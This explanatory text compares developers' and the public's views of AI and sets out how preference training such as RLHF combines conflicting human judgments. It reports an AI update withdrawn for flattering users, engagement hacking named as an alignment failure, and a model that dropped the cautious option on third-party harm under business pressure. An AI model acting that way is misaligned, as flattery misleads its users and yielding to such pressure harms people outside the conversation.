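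Surveys about AI in general show less agreement between developers and the public than surveys about AI replies. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which the Pew Research Center put the same questions to more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17 per cent of the public. The public was also far more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, at 64 per cent against 39 per cent of the experts. But almost identical shares of the two groups, well over half of each, worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

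Pew's experts had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them, so they are only a rough stand-in for developers. Many work at universities and have no say over what a company trains. Their optimism is also a forecast, and people with the same values can make different forecasts.

Anthropic has since run a much larger survey of the American public, which it plans to repeat regularly. Unlike its earlier research, the survey includes people who don't use AI. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives some of the figures. Of 51,993 respondents, 71 per cent wanted regulation of AI, and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to govern what they build. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48 per cent included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Therapy and relief from loneliness came last. Sixty-four per cent were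 worried about jobs, and 56 per cent about people losing the ability to think without AI.

Companion apps can still have satisfied users despite the low rank of loneliness. Chai's users chatted for much longer when the app selected for engagement, and a product can suit the minority who choose it while most people see little need for it. But that minority's enthusiasm counts for less when "the public" includes people who live with a technology without using it.

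*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which half the voters thought AI was moving too fast. Changing how an AI system replies could not resolve that concern. A person might agree with every sentence of a Model Spec and still want the company behind it to slow down. Developers and the public can therefore largely agree on how a system should reply but disagree on whether, and how quickly, anyone should build the next model.

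### When the developer gains from what people click

Researchers at AI companies regard some commercial incentives as a danger. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, list engagement hacking among the existing failures of alignment. They also warn about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their employers may still have such incentives.

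The best measurement of the conflict comes from social media. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm with 806 users in February 2023. They asked each user's opinion of about ten tweets that the algorithm had put at the top of the user's feed and about ten that a chronological feed would have shown.

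Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection as a whole, but not its political tweets. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted on most subjects, but a bad one on politics.

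Clicks are a form of revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want rather than what they say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' own ratings, anger and hostility fell, but the share of tweets agreeing with the user's side tended to rise. People may say they want to hear only from their allies, and a developer who treats that stated preference as the real one isn't obviously serving them better.

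In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, users in live tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

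By the measures in use that week, the flattering model was the best option for both users and the company. Users rated it well, and the company's figures looked good. Both sides turned against it once people saw how it behaved across many conversations. On Twitter, the developer's goal of engagement diverged from what users said they wanted. In this case the measure of what users wanted was itself wrong, so a survey of thumbs-up ratings taken before the release would have shown a large overlap between users' preferences and the developer's.

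Advertising creates a more direct conflict, because a third party pays for attention or sales. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and promised the ads would not influence the answers. If the promise holds, advertisers can't buy recommendations. OpenAI's income could still grow with the number of messages people send, as it does for the developer in the blood-test example who sells advertising by the minute. Outsiders can test for bought recommendations by comparing answers with and without a sponsor. To find out whether a developer is training for longer conversations, they would have to know what it rewards in training.

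### Whose interests does training put first?

A developer's training can also change how a model ranks other people's interests. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied this with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One was the raw text predictor, and Meta had trained the other to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that a system can realistically give once its developer has trained it.

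Park wrote eight business decisions, such as whether a firm should move a factory. In each one, five interested parties made requests, and the model had to rank the five. When a firm had to cut costs, for example, shareholders wanted better margins, employees wanted no layoffs, customers wanted the same service, communities wanted to keep local jobs, and a fifth party spoke for sustainability. Park repeated each decision 50 times, which gave 400 rankings for each version.

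| | Before Meta's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Distance from equal treatment | 0.316 | 0.300 |

The last row adds up how far each party's weight is from an equal fifth, so 0 would mean perfect balance. Training shifted the model from favouring shareholders to favouring customers but hardly changed this total.

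Park converts the average ranks into weights by giving five points for first place, down to one for last, and dividing by the total of 15. On that scale, shareholders fell from 27.9 to 19.9 per cent of the weight, almost exactly an equal share among the five parties, while customers rose from 20.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other three parties together rose only from 51.3 to 52.6 per cent. Since employees gained a statistically significant amount, communities and sustainability can't have gained more than about one percentage point between them. The training therefore moved the model towards the people who buy from the firm and scarcely towards everyone else affected by what it does, such as communities.

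The result comes from one pair of small models and concerns shareholders of invented firms, so it doesn't show that Meta trained against its own interest. Park also didn't ask any people to rank the five parties, so there is no way to tell whether the training brought the model closer to the public's preferences or just replaced one bias with another.

In a second study, Park used 20 dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food producer show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either halt production or carry on and monitor it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cautious or considerate option every time. Park then added pressure to the dilemmas with a reminder of the duty to shareholders, a looming bankruptcy or aggressive competitors. GPT-5 mini's usual choice changed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one. Neither model's choice changed in dilemmas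 about physical safety or honesty. In those about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini's choice changed in seven of nine cases and Claude's in one.

Park is concerned that the business buying the model can't change these limits by prompting. People who eat the food would probably be glad that the limits are fixed. A developer's rules can serve the public because they frustrate the paying customer. The two models differ most where the harm falls on outsiders.

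### Disagreement within the public

How does the gap between a developer and the public compare with the gaps among the public? Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer a way to measure both. They define misalignment in a population as the chance that two members, picked at random, hold conflicting goals. If the goals exclude each other, $n_g$ people hold goal $g$ and the population has $n$ members, this is

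$$M = \frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,n_g\,n_{g'}}{n(n-1)}.$$

If 70 people in a group of 100 want a chatbot to discuss politics frankly and 30 want it to avoid the subject, the misalignment is $2 \times 70 \times 30 / (100 \times 99)$, or 0.42. An even split gives about 0.5, the maximum for two goals in a large group. With four goals the maximum is about 0.75.

A developer who sides with the 70 conflicts with the other 30, and so with a randomly chosen person 30 per cent of the time. Two randomly chosen members of the public conflict more often than that. More generally, in a large population where a share $p_g$ holds each goal, two randomly chosen people conflict with probability $1 - \sum p_g^2$. The sum is an average of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves, so it can't be larger than the biggest share. A developer who adopts the most popular goal therefore conflicts with a randomly chosen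 person no more often than two such people conflict with each other.

A developer who sides with the 30 per cent conflicts with the other 70 per cent of people. Even the best single position available conflicts with 30 per cent, so the developer could remove 40 points of the conflict by siding with the majority.

Kierans and colleagues' overall score would barely register a conflict between a developer and its users. It draws every agent with the same probability, so one developer among millions of users hardly affects it, even though that developer's goal shapes what all of them get. The model does account for agents caring more about some subjects than others, by multiplying each conflict by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights. If a user gives a subject a weight of 1 and the developer gives it 0.25, their conflict counts for half. But these weights measure how much an agent cares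 about a subject, and a developer can have a great deal of power over a subject it cares little about. The model's separate scores for each subject are more helpful, since OpenAI's participants largely agreed with the company about honesty and disagreed with it about sex and politics.

People often disagree about a chatbot's replies. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who gave 27,375 ratings of a chatbot's replies on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. In 85.3 per cent of cases, people rating the same reply on the same quality did not all give the same rating.

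That number makes the disagreement sound larger than it is, because any difference in ratings counts. On average, about three people rated each reply. Suppose half of all raters would give a reply a 4, a quarter a 3 and a quarter a 5. Three such raters would differ 84 per cent of the time, even though no rating is more than one point from 4. The material may also have increased disagreement. The prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filtering, which Ali and colleagues chose partly so that raters would see a broad range of problematic replies.

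Ali and colleagues' comparison of groups is more informative. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. When the researchers trained models on one group's ratings instead of another's, the results differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. A developer's choice of raters therefore affects what it builds, though not enormously in this case.

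But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A developer who averaged the ratings of women or conservatives, rather than those of the whole public, would get a slightly more accurate average for that group, but it would still hide most of the disagreement.

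The same person can also hold conflicting views about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews an AI conducted with Claude users in 159 countries, and finds that hope and alarm coexisted in each person more than they divided people into camps. A lawyer in Israel, for example, saves time by letting AI review contracts but fears losing the ability to read without it, and usage data would record only the time saved.

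In *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues tested with 982 people whether replies that met more of the crowd's criteria were the ones people preferred. Scores based on these criteria put about 75 per cent of pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60 per cent of the time. Even a score that always matched the majority's choice would be wrong about the minority, so a good part of this shortfall may be disagreement that no common standard would remove.

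### Who chooses the questions?

In each of the companies' exercises, the organisers decided what the public could disagree about. For the public constitution, the Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to a constitution would enable the model to do that. It also removed a statement that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. The reasons for these removals may have been sound, but the 50 per cent overlap excludes these views about what AI should do and who should have it.

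OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the replies. It also says that it is less likely to adopt changes higher up in its hierarchy of rules, so the public had the most influence over the rules OpenAI considers least important. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to check that its proposed changes were what they had meant. It describes the work as a first step and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such exercises.

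*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the principles chosen in the public exercise applied even when the person using the model disagreed with some or all of them. Most laws also apply to people who disagree with them, but voters can usually repeal a law, and the participants had no power to call a second vote.

An open question lets people choose which issues to raise. PRISM, an academic survey, asked people to imagine instructing a language model and to describe in their own words how it should and shouldn't behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses the answers and warns that they are brief, "top of mind" preferences, which probably reflect what people had recently seen in the media and how well they knew AI. Someone who has never used a flattering chatbot is unlikely to ask for one that doesn't flatter. A company can remind people of such issues by giving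 them a list of questions, but the company then decides which issues to include.

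## How does ordinary preference training treat disagreement?

People often disagree about which of two replies is better, but a developer using RLHF usually combines everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward function to them, ignoring who made which choice. If 60 of 100 people choose one reply and 40 choose the other, the data look the same as if one person had compared the two 100 times and chosen the first 60 times. The Bradley–Terry model was designed for the second case, in which a single set of rewards exists and the variation is noise.

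### Pooled comparisons work like an election

Suppose users ask a chatbot which of two parties has the better tax plan. It could give its own opinion (A), summarise the case for each side (B) or decline to answer (C). Sixty per cent of people rank A over B over C. The other 40 per cent rank B over C over A, since they would rather get no answer than a machine's opinion. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of responses.

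| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own opinion | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: both sides | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: no answer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The rewards that best fit the overall results rank B first, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. With A's reward set at 0, B gets 0.31 and C gets −1.24. These rewards imply that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, but B actually wins only 40 per cent. No single set of rewards can reproduce all three pairwise results.

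The reason lies in how the fitting works. Training adjusts the rewards until no small change would make the recorded choices more likely. At that point, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, each reply's average win rate under the fitted model equals its average win rate in the data. When all pairs are equally common, this means

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sum_{j \ne i} P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

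A reply with a higher reward has a higher average win rate under the model, so the rewards must rank the replies by their average win rates in the data.

Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter usually gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. A hundred voters would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, in the same proportions as the averages in the table. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that reward fitting follows this rule when people's preferences differ, assuming unlimited data and a reward function that can give each reply any number. The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

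Developers can change the voting rule without meaning to. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training acts as a Borda count even when its designers want to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. Many developers also collect several votes on each pair of replies and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues note that training then follows a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat by majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A would now come first.

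### The choice of comparisons affects the winner

The Borda result also depends on which replies the developer puts up for comparison. Suppose the developer draws both replies in each pair at random from a pool. An independent calculation shows that B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A comes first if C makes up less. B's advantage is that it always beats C, so it does better when C appears more often. The developer can therefore change whether A or B comes first by changing how often C appears, even though nobody ranks C first.

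Paraphrases can have the same effect. If the pool holds four wordings of B instead of one, and all six replies are equally common, then C makes up only a sixth of the pool and A comes first. B loses its lead because versions of it were added, though nobody has changed their mind. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as close.

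Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this sensitivity in real opinions. They estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and calculated the Borda rankings of the answer options. Changing how often each option entered the comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top-ranked option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than a quarter of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The ranking was robust for most questions, but a developer couldn't tell from the fitted reward which ones were sensitive.

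### When is B a defensible choice?

Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 per cent of people rank A last. On a divisive political question, a reply that everyone can accept may well be better than one that a narrow majority loves. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as attractive because it rewards broad acceptability. The classic objection is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

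Whether B makes people better off depends on how strongly they feel, which the rankings don't show. These two sets of rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, fit the same rankings:

| | The 60% | The 40% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people like B | A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | B 1, C 0.5, A 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Most people dislike B | A 1, B 0.1, C 0 | B 1, C 0.95, A 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

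If people always choose the reply they prefer, both populations produce identical comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons like these can always rank outputs by average reward. More annotators wouldn't help, because the comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses.

### Should a reward function respect majorities?

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, take a different approach and ask which principles any fair way of combining rankings should satisfy. Two are central to their argument:

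- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers one output to another, the reward function must rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward function is capable of producing that ranking, it must do so.

In the tax example, majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the second principle requires the order A, B, C. Ordinary fitting puts B first, which violates this principle. Someone who thinks B is the better choice will see this as a reason to reject the principle, since it lets a bare majority impose the option the minority likes least.

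The first principle is much harder to reject. Ordinary fitting satisfies it if each output can have any reward, because an output that everyone prefers to another must also have the higher Borda count. But a real reward model must score outputs it has never seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. Ge and colleagues study the simplest kind, a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that fitting it in the usual way can violate both principles.

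Their construction is easier to follow if the features are length and use of sources. Suppose there are three replies: a long one with sources, a medium one with the same sources and a short one without any. Sixty per cent of people rank them from longest to shortest, and 40 per cent rank them in reverse. The average win rates, from longest to shortest, are 60, 50 and 40 per cent, so the best-fitting rewards rise in equal steps with length. Length alone explains that pattern perfectly, and the fit gives sources no weight.

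Suppose there is also a very slightly shorter copy of each reply, and the short reply's copy includes a trace of sourcing. Everyone prefers this copy to the original short reply, the majority because it values sources highly and the minority because it likes brevity. The fitted reward still ranks the copy lower because it depends almost entirely on length. The unanimous preference hardly affects the overall fit because the two replies' features differ so little.

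Ge and colleagues propose a rule called "leximax Copeland subject to PO". It gives each output a Copeland score, which is the number of other outputs it beats by majority. First place goes to the highest-scoring output that a permitted reward function can put there, second place to the highest-scoring remaining output that can go second, and so on. No output may rank above one that everyone prefers to it. The rule satisfies both principles, and a computer can apply it fairly quickly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives another method that satisfies both and also puts first any output that beats every other by majority.

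Applying the rule requires knowing which reply the majority prefers in every pair. In a large training set, many pairs probably get only one vote, so a developer would first have to estimate those majorities. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to provide a way of comparing methods, not to outperform existing ones. Their result shows that violations of unanimity can happen, but not how often they occur in large models that learn their own features.

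### How much welfare can be lost?

Another way to judge a training method is by how well off it leaves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of } \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}.$$

Utilities run from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the possible utility. Each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, in which $\eta$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) sets how consistently they pick the output they prefer. At $\eta = 4.6$, a person picks their favourite over their least favourite 99 per cent of the time.

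Choices that vary in this way carry some information about strength of feeling, but not enough. Suppose 19 per cent of people value one output at 1 and every other output at 0, while the remaining 81 per cent value that output at 0 and every other output at 0.1. At $\eta = 4.6$, the minority picks its output almost every time, while the majority picks the alternative only 61 per cent of the time. When their choices are pooled, every pair of outputs splits 50 to 50. The minority's output has an average value of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the pooled comparisons don't distinguish it from them.

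Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is 2.34 at $\eta = 4.6$. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against rival models without fitting a reward, achieves exactly this bound. RLHF does worse:

| Method | Worst case at $\eta = 4.6$ | As $\eta$ grows |
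|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | About $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF, free to move far from its starting model | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | At least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ |
| RLHF, kept close to its starting model | Not bounded by 5.5 | At least exponential |

The last row matters most in practice, because developers normally keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose a reply C appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it, so the model is really choosing between two other replies, A and B. A is worth 0.22 to 96 per cent of people, and B is worth 1 to the other 4 per cent. The majority likes C far more than either, so both usually lose to it, but B wins 4.9 per cent of the time and A wins 4.6 per cent. RLHF then favours B, although A's average utility is about five times as high. The errors from pooling can therefore favour a tiny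 minority over the majority.

If the developer can choose the pairs in any pattern, RLHF's distortion has no limit. Gölz and colleagues see the same danger in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases built to defeat the method, which may do much better on ordinary data. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared replies come from the starting model, as they often do. High average utility also doesn't guarantee fair treatment, and they describe it as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

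### What can be learned when people's types are hidden?

Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and take the average reward across types as the goal. They prove that no method can reliably use anonymous comparisons to learn even how responses rank by this average.

Their example concerns the length of summaries. Three equally large groups value the options as follows:

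| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest average win rate under Bradley–Terry choices, at 50.3 per cent against 49.8 for the others. A single fitted reward therefore ranks medium summaries first, even though hardly anyone strongly wants them.

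A developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people, and correct for this, if it knows only that the same person made two particular choices. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with three groups whose favourite outputs lay at different points. Training favoured the middle point until the correction was applied, and then favoured the two outer points, which also had the highest average reward. A developer that pays its annotators presumably knows which choices came from the same person, so this information should be easy to keep. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify all the types if preferences have a suitably simple structure.

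If every group labels every pair, the developer can find the best policy exactly by training only on the pairs where all groups agree. Strong preferences still count, even though this leaves out every pair with disagreement. When the three groups compare a medium summary with a short one, all three choose medium 2.5 per cent of the time and all three choose short 6.9 per cent of the time. Unanimous votes for medium are rare because the group that strongly prefers short summaries seldom chooses medium. The odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of short reflect the sum of the groups' reward differences.

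The drawback is that the other 91 per cent of the labelled pairs go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons cannot avoid this waste if it is always to find the best policy given enough data. The alternative is to fit a separate reward for each group and average the rewards, which uses all the data but requires several models.

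Developers can also look for hidden disagreement without knowing anything about the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of possible rewards to each reply instead of a single number. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and removed the labels that marked which standard applied. In one version of the method, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. The drop showed that the data contained conflicting standards.

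Those conflicting standards made the reward model more likely to score harmful answers above safe ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A single reward model fitted to the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one fitted to the harmlessness data alone. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range of possible rewards cut the rate to 13 per cent, while accuracy at recognising helpful replies fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This cautious scoring suits safety, but on a political question it would penalise any reply that people disagree about.

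### Two ways to lose a minority view

A minority's view can disappear when the developer fits one reward. It can also disappear in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to score well on that reward, even if the reward is perfect.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another. An accurate reward function scores the first answer 0.04 higher, and a model trained only to maximise reward will then give that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

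The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens the effect. If that model gave both answers equally often, a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$ would keep the split at 51 to 49. At $\beta = 0.1$ the first answer's share would be 60 per cent, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it would be 98 per cent. But the penalty also preserves the starting model's own bias. If that model gave the first answer 90 per cent of the time, the share at $\beta = 1$ would still be just over 90 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found that such bias was common in the two models they tested.

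They propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that each output's probability is proportional to $e^r$. To keep the text readable, they apply the bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model. In their tests, the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's fell by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B, both fairly small language models. But at one setting, Llama's replies became nearly twice as long and somewhat less fluent by a standard measure.

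Matching the reward function is not the same as matching people, however. In the tax example, assuming a starting model that produces all three replies equally often, the fitted rewards lead to these shares:

| | A: own opinion | B: both sides | C: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choices | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Output matches the fitted reward | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ | 5% | 95% | 0% |
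| Reward maximised without a penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Matching prevents collapse, but B is still the most common reply, and one user in nine gets the refusal, which nobody ranks first. Fixing only the first step doesn't protect minorities either. A reward that followed the majority would rank A first, and training hard on it would give everyone A, including the 40 per cent who like it least.

Collapse can be desirable when only one answer is correct, as with the blood test. But we can't tell from a reward function alone whether people disagree because some are mistaken or because they reasonably want different things.

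### The case for a single reward

Despite these problems, a single reward is simple and uses data well. The developer needs only one reward model and one language model, and doesn't have to sort people into groups or ask users which group they belong to. Every comparison helps to fit the same function. With separate rewards for ten groups, each would have about a tenth of the data, unless training shared information between the models.

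It also does little harm where people largely agree. In the tax example, the fit goes against the majority only because the majority is fairly small. If more than two thirds of people ranked A first, A would also have the highest Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a single reward ranks outputs by their average utility if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every output. These conditions could hold when people share a standard but apply it unevenly, such as when they judge which of two explanations is clearer.

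The measured loss of accuracy can be modest even when people disagree. Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B reward models on choices by three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the anonymous choices agreed with the groups' true average in 89.6 per cent of test cases. Training on unanimous choices raised this to 93.9 per cent, but the researchers had to keep sampling choices from all three groups for each pair of texts until the groups agreed.

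*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly concludes that RLHF is often effective when its target is well defined. But training fixes one way of weighing competing goals, which is a drawback if a later user would weigh them differently.

A high level of agreement does not guarantee safety if the few who disagree are affected much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal subsidy for students from low-income families. If the information lowered utility by 0.05 for each of these users, who make up 80 per cent of the total, and raised it by 0.9 for each of the other 20 per cent, including it would raise average utility by 0.14. But users would still prefer answers without it by 80 to 20, so the chatbot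 would learn to leave it out.

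## Which rules can combine conflicting preferences into one policy?

A developer who knows that Pell Grant information matters greatly to a fifth of students still has to decide how much that fifth should count. The answer depends on the rule for combining people's preferences into a policy, meaning how often the model gives each possible response to a prompt. Suppose 70 per cent of a chatbot's users belong to one group and 30 per cent to another, and they value three responses as follows:

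| Response | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Weighted average | Weighted Nash product | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | **0.70** | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | **0.6** |

The weighted average weights each group's value by the group's size and picks X. The weighted Nash product is $u_1^{0.7}\,u_2^{0.3}$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values to the two groups, and it is zero if either group gets nothing. The maximin rule depends only on the lowest value. The Nash product and maximin both pick Z.

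Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, treat all three as members of one family. With the groups' sizes as weights, the formula is

$$W_\rho = \left(0.7\,u_1^{\rho} + 0.3\,u_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the average. It becomes the Nash product as $\rho$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $\rho$ falls without limit. In the example, the choice switches from X to Z once $\rho$ drops below about 0.7, so a fairly mild concern about unequal outcomes is enough to reject the majority's favourite.

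### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the maximin rule to language models. Their objective is to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They don't assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and sets up one reward model for each.
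2. An algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Each reward model trains on the choices of the people assigned to it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the assignments settle.
4. The algorithm finds the group that gets the lowest average reward from the current language model, trains the language model a little towards that group's reward, and repeats.

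If the language model mostly writes X, the 30 per cent are worst off, and the next step favours Y and Z. If it overshoots towards Y, the 70 per cent become worst off, and the next step favours X and Z, so Z gains in both cases.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with an impossibility theorem about single rewards. They compare what a group gets from a model trained on the pooled reward with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. The shortfall is at least proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population and $\epsilon$ measures how unusual its preferences are. Small groups with unusual tastes therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall. But no shared model can match every group's own model when tastes conflict, so maximin leaves shortfalls too. Z gives the 70 per cent only 0.6, whereas a model of their own would give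 them 1.

The main experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences. The algorithm sorted all the users into the correct groups after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on increasingly lopsided mixtures of the two groups. The win rates below are against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge.

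| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

Even when the majority was only twice as large as the minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss. MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority without visibly hurting the majority. With only 50 test prompts, chance could easily move any win rate by 7 points, but the minority did better under MaxMin-RLHF in all three pairs of groups tested.

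In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. Short, positive reviews were optimal for both groups, because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone. The experiment is useful evidence that pooled training can miss such an optimum in practice, but it offers little guidance on what to do when groups really conflict.

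Maximin's weakness is that it ignores group size. If the 30 per cent shrank to one user in a thousand, the rule would still pick Z, and 999 people would each lose 0.4 so that one person could gain 0.6.

### Welfare rules with labelled parties

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer records which party each comparison came from and can choose to maximize the average, the Nash product or the minimum of the parties' utilities. They show why the party labels are needed with an example of two equal parties. One values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the comparisons are pooled without labels, the three options look equally good however many comparisons the developer collects, so A might win by chance and leave the second party with nothing. With labels, maximizing either the Nash product or the minimum picks B.

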